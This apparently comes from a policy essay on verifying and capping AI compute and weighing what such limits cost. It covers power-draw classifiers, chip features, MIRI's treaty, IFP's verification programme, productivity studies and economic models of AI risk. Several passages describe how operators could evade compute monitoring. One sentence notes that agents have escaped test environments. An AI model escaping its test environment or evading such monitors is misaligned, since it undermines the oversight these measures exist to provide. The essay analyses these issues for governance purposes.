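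Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of one Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second, in 930 recordings of five seconds each. The chip ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Gargiulo used a probe outside the chip because an operator could falsify the chip's own readings.

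A classifier that is 97% accurate would still produce many false alarms. Suppose an inspector tests 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are hidden training, and the classifier misclassifies 3% of each kind. It catches 97 of the hidden jobs but also flags 297 of the others, so about three out of four alarms are false. The meter would be useful for deciding where to look more closely, but not as proof of a violation.

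The more important question is how well such a classifier works against someone trying to cheat. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses more than 1,400 records of the chips' ordinary readings. Of its 93 training jobs, 59 imitated inference or computing unrelated to AI. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the workload an operator declares with the current the chip draws. These are the right tests, but a laboratory with billions at stake would try much harder to avoid detection than a research team simulating one.

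A cheaper option is to use a single meter for many chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests this on simulated power data for a whole data centre, in which one dominant job runs over a background of small training jobs. A search made up of 10,000 trials has no dominant job, so it would look much like the background and might well go undetected.

All this work is experimental. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years, if they made a serious effort to build and install special-purpose hardware.

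### Checks built into chips

Features built into chips could also help with oversight. Nvidia already sells chips with a security feature called Confidential Computing. IFP would like a more robust version that lets operators prove claims about a chip's use without revealing the data on it. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking in exported advanced chips. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2026, and the Senate's annual defence bill includes a companion version, according to Mondaq. Tracking would help find smuggled chips but would not show what they are being used for.

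Scher thinks detailed reporting by the chips themselves would be ideal, but doubts that current chips are secure enough, because the owner may be a government that physically holds the chips and has the skill to tamper with them.

Another idea is to limit how quickly groups of chips can exchange data. In a large training run, thousands of chips must constantly share their updates, so slow connections make the run very inefficient. Inference needs little communication. The limit would not hinder the AutoML search, because a group of 64 chips could finish one trial of 10^22 operations in about four and a half days without exchanging data with any other group. At that rate, 1,000 such groups would finish all 10,000 trials in 45 days.

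Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the work. The operator would declare each job and supply enough detail for someone else to repeat part of it. If 5% of the declarations were false, rerunning 60 jobs chosen at random would expose at least one of them about 95% of the time. This would also work for the small trials, but only on chips that the inspectors knew about.

### Limits on the share of compute for research

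A regulator could limit research directly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides a laboratory's compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. The laboratory would report how much compute it uses for each, and the regulator would cap the amount used for capability research.

No such cap exists. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that a White House accord of that year sets no amount of compute for safety research and doesn't settle whether it should come from serving customers or from capability research. Chan and colleagues think companies could report how they divide their compute fairly easily, because they track it closely to control costs. The main difficulty is sorting compute into categories. Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its R&D compute went to safety relied on best-effort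 labels for a single week.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* argues that the compute for extra safety work should come from the share used for research. Anthropic told investors that demand for compute has exceeded its capacity and that it is "first and foremost a research lab", so it seems to sell less than its customers would buy in order to keep chips for research. A regulator who also counted the risk of catastrophe would reduce research rather than ration customers further. This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions, including how much extra compute speeds up research.

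*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a way to calculate how long a cap would last. In its model, a company's compute doubles every six months, half of it goes to capability research, and research speeds up with the square root of the compute it uses. If a regulator cut the research share to 25%, progress would at first slow by 29%, as in the earlier example of a halved research effort. Six months later the company would have twice as many chips, so research would have as much compute as before the cut. To hold research compute steady, the regulator would have to halve the share every six months, from 50% to about 6% after a year and a half.

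Even that would not hold the pace steady, because better AI systems make research more productive. In the same model, for the same compute, an AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything makes research ten times as fast as one that has only just automated software engineering. The regulator would have to cut research compute a hundredfold to offset this. A cap on the amount of compute would not loosen whenever the company bought more chips, but it would still need regular tightening.

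### Better methods and the use of finished models

Every limit on compute weakens as AI methods improve. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. Cunningham and colleagues more recently estimated that efficiency doubles every nine months, which is somewhat slower.

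A legislature could plan for a steady decline in the compute needed by lowering its threshold on a schedule, but sudden drops are harder to plan for. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to almost two years of progress.

Finding better methods also takes compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that researchers who want to test ideas at scale need a lot of chips, which makes them easier to detect. It concedes that nobody outside the laboratories knows how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research.

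Training thresholds also generally exclude the compute used to do research with finished models. An agent uses inference when it proposes an experiment, writes the code and reads the results. This compute counts towards a training threshold only in the EU, and only when the model generates private training data. The 30,000 agents working on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026 could have contributed a great deal to the next model without adding to its official compute total. The EU's Joint Research Centre treats the growth of inference as a limitation of compute thresholds.

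### Telling research from customer use

A power meter would not help much here. An agent writing a training script and an agent writing a customer's web page are both doing inference, perhaps with the same model, so their patterns of power use would probably look alike.

Accounts would work better. An auditor could separate internal from external use fairly well, because customers' requests come from outside the company and generate income. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the ratio of internal to external use, because a company whose internal use grows faster than its sales is probably automating more of its research. A laboratory could cheat by having a friendly company buy the service and send the results back. The accounts also would not show whether an engineer was repairing the payroll system or improving the training code.

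Making that distinction requires reading the requests, which contain the company's most valuable secrets. IFP describes a possible solution in which an AI inspector would read the sensitive files, report only whether the company had broken the rule, and then have its memory wiped. The company and the regulator would both have to trust the inspector, and the technology is not mature.

Some researchers want to avoid the problem by allowing inference and temporarily banning all training. Inspectors would rerun samples of a data centre's output to confirm that it was running only permitted models. AI 2040, a scenario that recommends an international agreement on AI, proposes starting with this kind of check and adding verified training later. The ban would stop the 10,000 trials, but agents running on a permitted model could design new training methods during it, and the laboratory could try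 them all as soon as it ended.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying entirely on this approach. The alternative is to check that each training run stays within agreed limits, which is technically harder but lets some training continue.

### MIRI's proposed treaty

Scher and colleagues, all from MIRI, propose the strictest compute limits. The United States and China would lead an agreement that bans any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would cover models well behind the frontier of 2026, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

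Countries would have to find their existing chips and move them to monitored sites. Outside these sites, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the assumed speed, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, but only 18 days for 10^22. If methods improved threefold a year, then after three years a cluster less powerful than one H100 could do the same work in the same time.

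The treaty would therefore restrict research as well as training. Scher and colleagues write that without the research restrictions, widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable. The research ban would also have to cover the AutoML search, because a laboratory could shrink each trial to just under 10^22 operations, run a few more trials, and never need approval for any of them.

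A ban on research is difficult to verify, and Scher calls this one of the plan's weak points. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only listed methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That argument weakens as AI does more of the research. A small group with many agents could replace a large department, so there would be fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers, although the agents would still need chips.

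The limits would last until researchers had a long record of solving safety problems, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such limits does not yet exist, and propose starting with transparency measures.

### The Institute for Progress's verification programme

IFP wants the United States to develop tools for verifying limits on compute, though it does not propose such limits now. Without these tools, governments that needed an agreement quickly would have to rely on crude measures such as large-scale inspections or closing data centres. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, similarly argues that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would let them reopen. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on these tools.

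IFP proposes a consortium of companies, charities and government, co-led by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It would provide hardware for experiments, offer prizes for well-defined problems such as identifying a workload from its power use, and eventually build a data centre whose work outsiders could verify.

The most interesting part is a contest in which each team would run real AI work on a small cluster and sign mock agreements about what it may do. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. This would address the main weakness of the experiments so far, in which researchers mostly try to detect evasions they devised themselves.

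IFP also wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund working prototypes. The model for this is Project Vela, which developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty against most nuclear tests. Intelligence agencies would search for undeclared data centres, since meters can't help with sites that inspectors don't know about.

The programme would be useful even without a treaty, because companies could use the same tools to prove to each other that they had kept a promise. But a cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, which is more than CAISI's annual budget. The programme therefore depends on Congress raising that budget to at least $84 million, as IFP requests.

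### Surveillance, secrecy and rivals' chips

Critics of compute monitoring fear that it would give governments too much power. A state that tracks chips, inspects training runs and interviews researchers could use the same tools against dissidents or disfavoured companies. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could be misused like this, but they think the present course is worse, because it might leave control of superintelligence with between one and ten people. They would limit abuse through narrow powers, transparency and joint international control. This reply is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence soon. The objection is weaker against a reporting duty that covers a handful of companies, since very few people would be under surveillance.

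Power meters may disclose secrets that companies want to protect. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites a 2022 finding that the magnetic field around a chip's power cables can reveal the structure of the neural network it is running. An inspector's probe could therefore expose a company's design as well as detect a violation. To protect the design, the meter would have to process the signal on site and report only a category such as "training", and both the company and the inspector would have to be able to examine the meter.

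The hardest objection, which Friedman makes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that being able to see a rival's chips does not give either government a reason to sign an agreement. He notes that AI 2040 itself gives its plan only a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and gives the agreement a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

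Diplomacy in late 2026 supports this caution. The United States and China had discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents, but by mid-November it was not yet working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Such a channel is a much smaller step than letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

Chinese and Western researchers have done some of the groundwork for a deal. Their joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), examines how the two countries could turn shared goals into claims that each could check, and finds that the available methods vary in maturity. According to IFP, countries often needed a way to verify a nuclear arms control agreement before they would sign it. Verification may not make a government want an agreement, but a government that wants one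 may still refuse to sign without verification.

Limits inside one country are much easier to enforce than international ones. IFP thinks the United States may be able to enforce domestic limits today without new technology, because the threat of legal action gives companies a reason to comply. Congress could require the few frontier laboratories to report their total compute, including discarded trials and internal inference, and let officials check the figures against cloud invoices and electricity bills. The remaining worry is that American laboratories would slow down while Chinese ones did not. IFP estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind, which leaves time for a waiting period of a few weeks but not for a pause of several years.

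## What the limits would cost

A limit on AI that writes software or builds AI keeps people from doing what they would have done with the systems it delays. Most proposals restrict a few laboratories and leave alone the coding tools already on sale, so any estimate should count the gains to ordinary programmers separately from those inside the laboratories.

### What coding tools do for programmers

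The newest controlled study is a pilot from the end of November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each of them Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, a model about four months newer. People with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Everyone used AI, so the pilot measures the gain from moving to a newer model. This is the right measure for judging a waiting period, which would delay the next model and leave people with the current one. However, a computer could score the task, and models do best on such tasks.

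*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, July 2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe with either an agent that edited their files or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about its own code. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, the agent group did little better than the chatbot group, even though it had started from better code. Programmers who understand their code less are also worse at checking it, so some of the extra speed is gained by weakening oversight.

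Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the abstract of METR's well-known 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well. AI use was allowed or disallowed at random for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

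From August 2025, METR (2026) ran a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten who had taken part before, tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). Among the 47 new recruits, they took 4% less (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers the data unreliable because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. The study therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, so the true gain was probably larger.

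Refusing to work without a tool is some evidence that it helps, but the developers in 2025 were also sure of a gain that did not exist. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Older trials tested tools that only complete a line or block of code. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) describes three such trials, covering 4,867 developers at work. Developers with the tool completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained the most. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed this literature and found 187 different measures of productivity, of which a typical study used five. They conclude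 that coding assistants can help, but the evidence does not support a simple answer that holds everywhere.

### From code to finished software

Users benefit from finished programs, and AI tools have increased the output of these much less than the amount of coding. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with similar developers a year earlier. Those who had adopted every type of AI tool, up to agents that work alone, saved 180% more changes to their code, worked on 50% more projects and released 30% more software. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose, but their total use did not.

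Companies show the same pattern. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed about 700 firms until March 2026. Agents led to 30% more lines of code but no significant rise in finished tasks, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviewers were the bottleneck. The time from submitting a change to accepting it grew by 49%, and the share of changes that reviewers sent back almost doubled, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026).

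Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, which means that AI's output mostly can't replace that work. If code and human review count equally towards a finished program, the standard formula with this elasticity gives 24% more finished software from 2.8 times as much code and the same amount of review. An unlimited amount of code would raise the gain only to 26%.

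These data end before the stronger models of summer 2026, and better models might take over more of the review. Still, the data suggest that programmers' customers would lose less from a delay than the 1.8-fold speed-up in METR's pilot implies. If the next model let companies finish 10% more software, a 45-day delay would lose them about 1.2% of a year's output. But the delays would accumulate, and after four generations every new model would reach customers six months late.

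### What the laboratories gain

Gains inside the laboratories are larger. Anthropic reports that each contributor added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, applies a standard economic formula to this figure. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, the formula gives 8^0.5, or 2.8 times as much research per person.

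Kwa (2026) gives reasons why this may be too high. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, and dividing by that factor lowers the result to about 2.1. Researchers also write tools that add little and that they would not have written by hand. Kwa estimates about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree. Research also needs computing power, which agents do not supply. After allowing for that, a 2.8-fold gain per researcher makes the whole laboratory about 1.8 times as fast, close to the doubling that METR later estimated.

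A rule on internal research would sacrifice part of this gain. The public would eventually lose too, because better models and their uses, such as finding new drugs, would arrive later. But the rule is meant to prevent faster progress. Whether the loss is justified depends on how people value extra income against the risk of disaster, a tradeoff that has been studied with two economic models.

### Growth against extinction

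Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how long a society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. In the simplest version, each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of human extinction. People can stop using the AI at any time, after which the risk disappears and consumption stays where it is.

One more year of AI is worth having as long as

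g > δ × v(c)

Here g is the growth from AI, δ is the yearly risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life to someone with consumption c, measured in years of that consumption. Jones puts v at 6 for Americans today, based on estimates of what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. The benefit of the first year is 10% and the loss from the added risk is 1% × 6, or 6%, so people should start using AI. As they get richer, v rises because another year of life becomes more valuable relative to another purchase, and they should stop when v reaches 10.

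How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich they already are. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

| γ | Consumption when people stop, compared with today | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction accepted |
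|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.6 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 2.4 | 2% |

With γ at 1, people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With γ at 2, they stop after less than five years. Economists often use values between 1 and 3, so the model gives no single answer on how much risk is worth taking. The result also depends on the yearly risk of extinction. If that risk is 2%, the loss from the first year is 12%, and people should never start.

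An AI that cures diseases justifies much more extinction risk than one that only makes people richer. Suppose people face a 1% chance of dying each year and discount the future by another 1%, so that their remaining life is worth 50 discounted years. If AI halved the death rate, it would be worth 67, and people who cared only about how long they live would accept a single extinction risk of up to 25%. Jones's fuller model gives similar figures even for people who want little extra consumption.

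Jones assumes that the yearly risk is known and constant, that one decision-maker acts for everyone, and that people can only use AI or stop. Most proposals for early limits would instead make AI safer but slow growth, and the same equations can be used to estimate the value of that trade. Suppose γ is 2 and a safety rule cuts growth from 10% to 9% but halves the yearly risk to 0.5%. People would then use AI for 11 years instead of 4.5 and become 2.7 times as rich instead of 1.6 times. Their total gain in expected well-being, compared with never using AI, would be more than three times as large as without the rule. If the rule failed to reduce the risk, its only effect would be to cut growth by a tenth.

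In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones uses the value US officials place on preventing a death when they judge safety rules, roughly $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per person. If the risk from AI is anywhere near 1%, very large spending could be worthwhile, provided it does reduce the risk.

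### When faster technology calls for slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT model a different choice, how fast to adopt a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may be dangerous. Nobody knows at first whether it is dangerous, and people grow more confident that it is safe as time passes without a disaster. If a disaster comes, the damage is proportional to how productive the technology has become, and some industries that have adopted it cannot switch back to the old one.

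A simplified example shows how these assumptions work together. An industry produces 100 a year with the old technology and would produce 110 if it switched today. The new technology has a 10% chance of proving dangerous next year, and if it does, there is a 50% chance that the industry will be unable to switch back. If it can't switch back, the damage is 1.5 times what the technology produces by then.

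If the new technology would produce 115 next year, the expected damage from switching now is 10% × 50% × 1.5 × 115, or 8.6. That is less than the 10 gained by starting a year early, so the industry should switch. If the technology improves faster and would produce 165 next year, the expected damage is 12.4, and the industry should wait. Waiting loses only the 10, since the industry can adopt the better version a year later if nothing goes wrong. If the industry could switch back from this faster-improving technology nine times out of ten, the expected damage would be only 2.5, and it should switch now.

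In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt a new technology too early because they do not bear all the damage it causes. A rule that treats every industry alike helps but is generally not enough, because industries differ in how much harm they could do. Those that could do little harm should adopt first. A hospital that uses AutoML to predict which patients will return can go back to its old method within a day. AI research is near the other extreme, since copied weights and successors built by a flawed model are hard to take back. The model therefore supports proposals that restrict the laboratories but not the hospital.

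The weakest assumption is that the danger becomes clearer with time even if no one adopts the technology. Running agents is how people learned that agents can escape from test environments. If learning requires use, a delay produces less knowledge, and small, closely watched use would be better than none. Neither model uses data on AI, so they can show what an argument for delay requires but not how long the delay should be.

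### What drug approval cost

Drug regulation provides some data on the cost of pre-approval. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that after a 1962 law required proof that new drugs work, the number introduced fell from about 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman calculated that patients lost more from having fewer new drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their medicines.

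Some of the fall had other causes. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. By this comparison, the American law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug.

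The benefits are harder to count. The best-known success came before the 1962 law. Frances Kelsey, an FDA examiner, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The rules at the time required only evidence of safety. The new law did remove many useless products, after officials reviewed more than 3,400 drugs already on sale and found about 1,050 ineffective.

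From 1992, fees from drug makers paid for more examiners at the FDA, and reviews became faster. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner and lost at most 56,000 to drugs that the agency later withdrew as unsafe. Slow review had therefore harmed patients, and hiring more staff reduced that harm. An AI regulator with too few examiners would probably also do harm through delay.

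Peltzman's findings apply only partly to AI. The losses he found came from requiring proof that a drug works, and hardly any AI proposal would make a laboratory prove that its model is useful. Licences for AI would be more like the older drug safety rules, which stopped thalidomide at a lower cost. Carpenter and Ezell add that the main expense of an approval system is the testing before the decision. Frontier laboratories already test their models heavily, so the extra cost could be small if the regulator accepted those tests, but very large if it demanded proof that nobody knows how to produce.

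The harms also differ, since a stolen model can hurt people who never used it, which makes early checks more valuable. But a drug company can sell a medicine for a decade or more after approval, while a model may be out of date within months, so a year of review would use up most of its commercial life.

### Small firms and regulatory capture

Compliance often costs a small company about as much as a large one. A review that costs $5 million is 0.05% of revenue for a laboratory that earns $10 billion a year and 10% for a company that earns $50 million. The smaller company may give up or sell itself to the larger one.

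Regulation has had such costs in other industries. Lacy Glenn Thomas found in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) that stricter drug rules badly damaged research at small American companies, while the largest gained more from the loss of competitors than they lost in research. After the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half, according to Janssen, Kesler and colleagues in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). Some of the lost apps may have misused people's data.

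A size test is the usual way to protect small firms from compliance costs, and it works fairly well for frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act would require a licensed review only for developers that had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A $5 million review would be at most 0.05% of that spending, and the price of chips keeps out far more competitors than the paperwork would. Small firms would be less protected if legislators later lowered the thresholds, or if customers started to demand official approval that they cannot get.

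A size test can also worsen regulatory capture, because a regulator with five companies to supervise hears mostly from those five. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competition. The Great American AI Act, the draft that came before the FRONTIER Act, shows how companies can gain and lose from the same bill. It would have required outside audits of developers with more than $500 million in revenue and stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that NetChoice, a technology industry group, warned that the audits could expose trade secrets. Two union presidents called the bill "a giveaway to the AI industry".

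The fear about trade secrets is reasonable, since auditors who visit several laboratories could carry ideas between them. It would help to require auditors to keep what they learn confidential and to bar them from taking jobs with competitors. A statute can also require public standards, make the regulator disclose its meetings with companies and preserve states' power to go further, all of which would guard against industry capture of the regulator.

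### Open-weight models

Rules written for online services can be impossible for an open-weight developer to follow. ControlAI's training licence, for example, would require a way to shut the system down. Since nobody can recall published weights, this condition would in effect ban publishing the weights of covered models.

Limits on open weights would hurt people who need to run a model themselves. A hospital may not want to send patient records to an outside company, and a company in a poor country may not be able to afford a subscription. Researchers also need open weights so they can study a model by looking inside it or retraining it. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, advised the government to monitor the risks and build the ability to act, but not to restrict open weights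 at that time.

Supporters of limits reply that the rule is needed precisely because released weights cannot be recalled. This is a strong argument for testing models before release, but a weaker one for banning all open models, most of which trail the frontier by some months. Once closed models of a given ability have been on sale for a while, people know roughly what they can do, and defenders have had time to prepare. A rule could therefore let developers freely publish weights below the level that closed models reached a year earlier, and require a test only above it. The main weakness of such a rule is that a Chinese developer could publish a stronger model anyway.

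### Fewer tools for defenders

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used models from OpenAI and Google, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026). A limit that kept these models from the researchers would have left the flaws in place until someone else, possibly a criminal, found them.

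AI shortened the time needed to find the PHP2Shell flaws, but thousands of website owners still had to install the fixes by hand, and attackers with the same models could look for the flaws in the meantime. Word of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed* (2026) reported no mass attacks.

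Defenders therefore benefit most from having a strong model before attackers do. The executive order of June 2026 provides for early access by trusted partners, and Anthropic's proposed 14-day wait exempts security work. The government's letter of 12 June made no exception for either at first, so defenders lost Mythos 5 and Fable 5 along with everyone else. A long ban would be worse, because defenders would stop getting better tools while people outside its reach kept improving theirs. The best answer is to write access for defenders into the rule itself, both for large companies and for the volunteers who maintain software such as PHP.

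### The lead over China

Jones's model assumes that someone can stop AI for everyone, but Congress can stop it only in the United States. If Chinese laboratories continued, an American pause would remove only part of the danger, so the case for it would be much weaker than the case for a joint pause. If it removed half, one more year of American AI would add a risk of 0.5% instead of 1%, and with γ at 2, people would want to continue for 11 years instead of 4.5.

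The proposals would shorten the United States' lead by very different amounts. IFP thinks that lead is eight months, and reporting duties would use up almost none of it. Under the earlier assumptions about a rival that never waits, a 60-day wait would shorten the lead by about 30 days per generation, so it would last eight generations. A complete pause would use up the lead in eight months, or sooner if American researchers moved abroad.

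Supporters of the limits have two good replies. The first is that some Chinese progress comes from American work, through published methods and distillation. If a laboratory delays releasing its best model, rivals have less to copy, so the gap would close more slowly than the arithmetic implies, though nobody outside the laboratories knows how much more slowly.

They also argue that the United States can lengthen its lead in other ways and use the extra time to work on safety. IFP recommends tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, fewer gaps in the controls on AI chips, action against distillation, better protection of model weights and faster construction of power plants and data centres. These measures would be useful even if fears about automated research proved wrong. They could also provoke Beijing and make it harder to reach a joint agreement, which would reduce the danger more than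 a longer lead would.

The lead is also less valuable if the leading system is unsafe. A country gains nothing by finishing first with a model it can't control, and it immediately loses its lead if the model is stolen. These risks are a reason to use some of the lead time for security, but not all of it, because a government with no lead has little to offer in a negotiation.

### Moving effort towards wider use

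The losses would be smaller if the chips and people that a limit frees went to useful work, as in IFP's conditional version of pacing. IFP expects that even a paced laboratory might improve its models much faster than laboratories do today.

The productivity studies make this more plausible. If customers are limited by how fast they can review code, a better model that writes more of it adds little, and an engineer who builds a good review tool may add more. Anthropic has more demand for its models than computing to serve them, so customers would immediately use the capacity of any chips moved from research. In Jones's terms, wider use of an existing model raises consumption without the extra risk of building a more dangerous one.

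A limit does not bring this about on its own, though. During a waiting period a laboratory may keep its researchers on the old model, and a pause that frightens off investors could leave it with less money to serve customers. Wider use also has risks, such as more fraud. The reply works best for a rule that does not restrict the company's sales, and poorly for a ban on deploying advanced models.

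### Who pays for each mechanism

| Mechanism | Who pays | What they lose | What would reduce the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reports and incident reports | The developers covered | Staff time and some confidentiality | Confidential filing of sensitive figures |
| Outside review | The largest developers | Fees, staff time and possible leaks of trade secrets | Secrecy duties for reviewers and a high size test |
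| Licence before training or release | Developers, and customers waiting for new models; small developers most, if the law covers them | Up to months per model | Enough examiners, fixed deadlines and clear tests |
| Government order without published criteria | One company and all its customers, including defenders | The whole service, without notice | Reasons, an appeal and exemptions for security work |
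| Waiting period before use in AI research | The leading laboratory, and later its customers | Days to weeks per generation, and a little of the lead over China | An exemption for safety work, and equal rules for all frontier laboratories |
| Open-ended pause | Laboratories, their customers, and patients who would benefit from new treatments | Newer models for as long as it lasts, and possibly the whole lead | An end date and an agreement with China |
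| Shutdown duty for every covered model | Open-weight developers, and the researchers and firms that run their models | The right to publish or download the strongest weights | Limiting the duty to models well ahead of those already on sale |
| Monitoring of computing power | Cloud companies, data centres and large developers | Record-keeping costs and some privacy | Reports of totals, and meters that disclose only a category of use |
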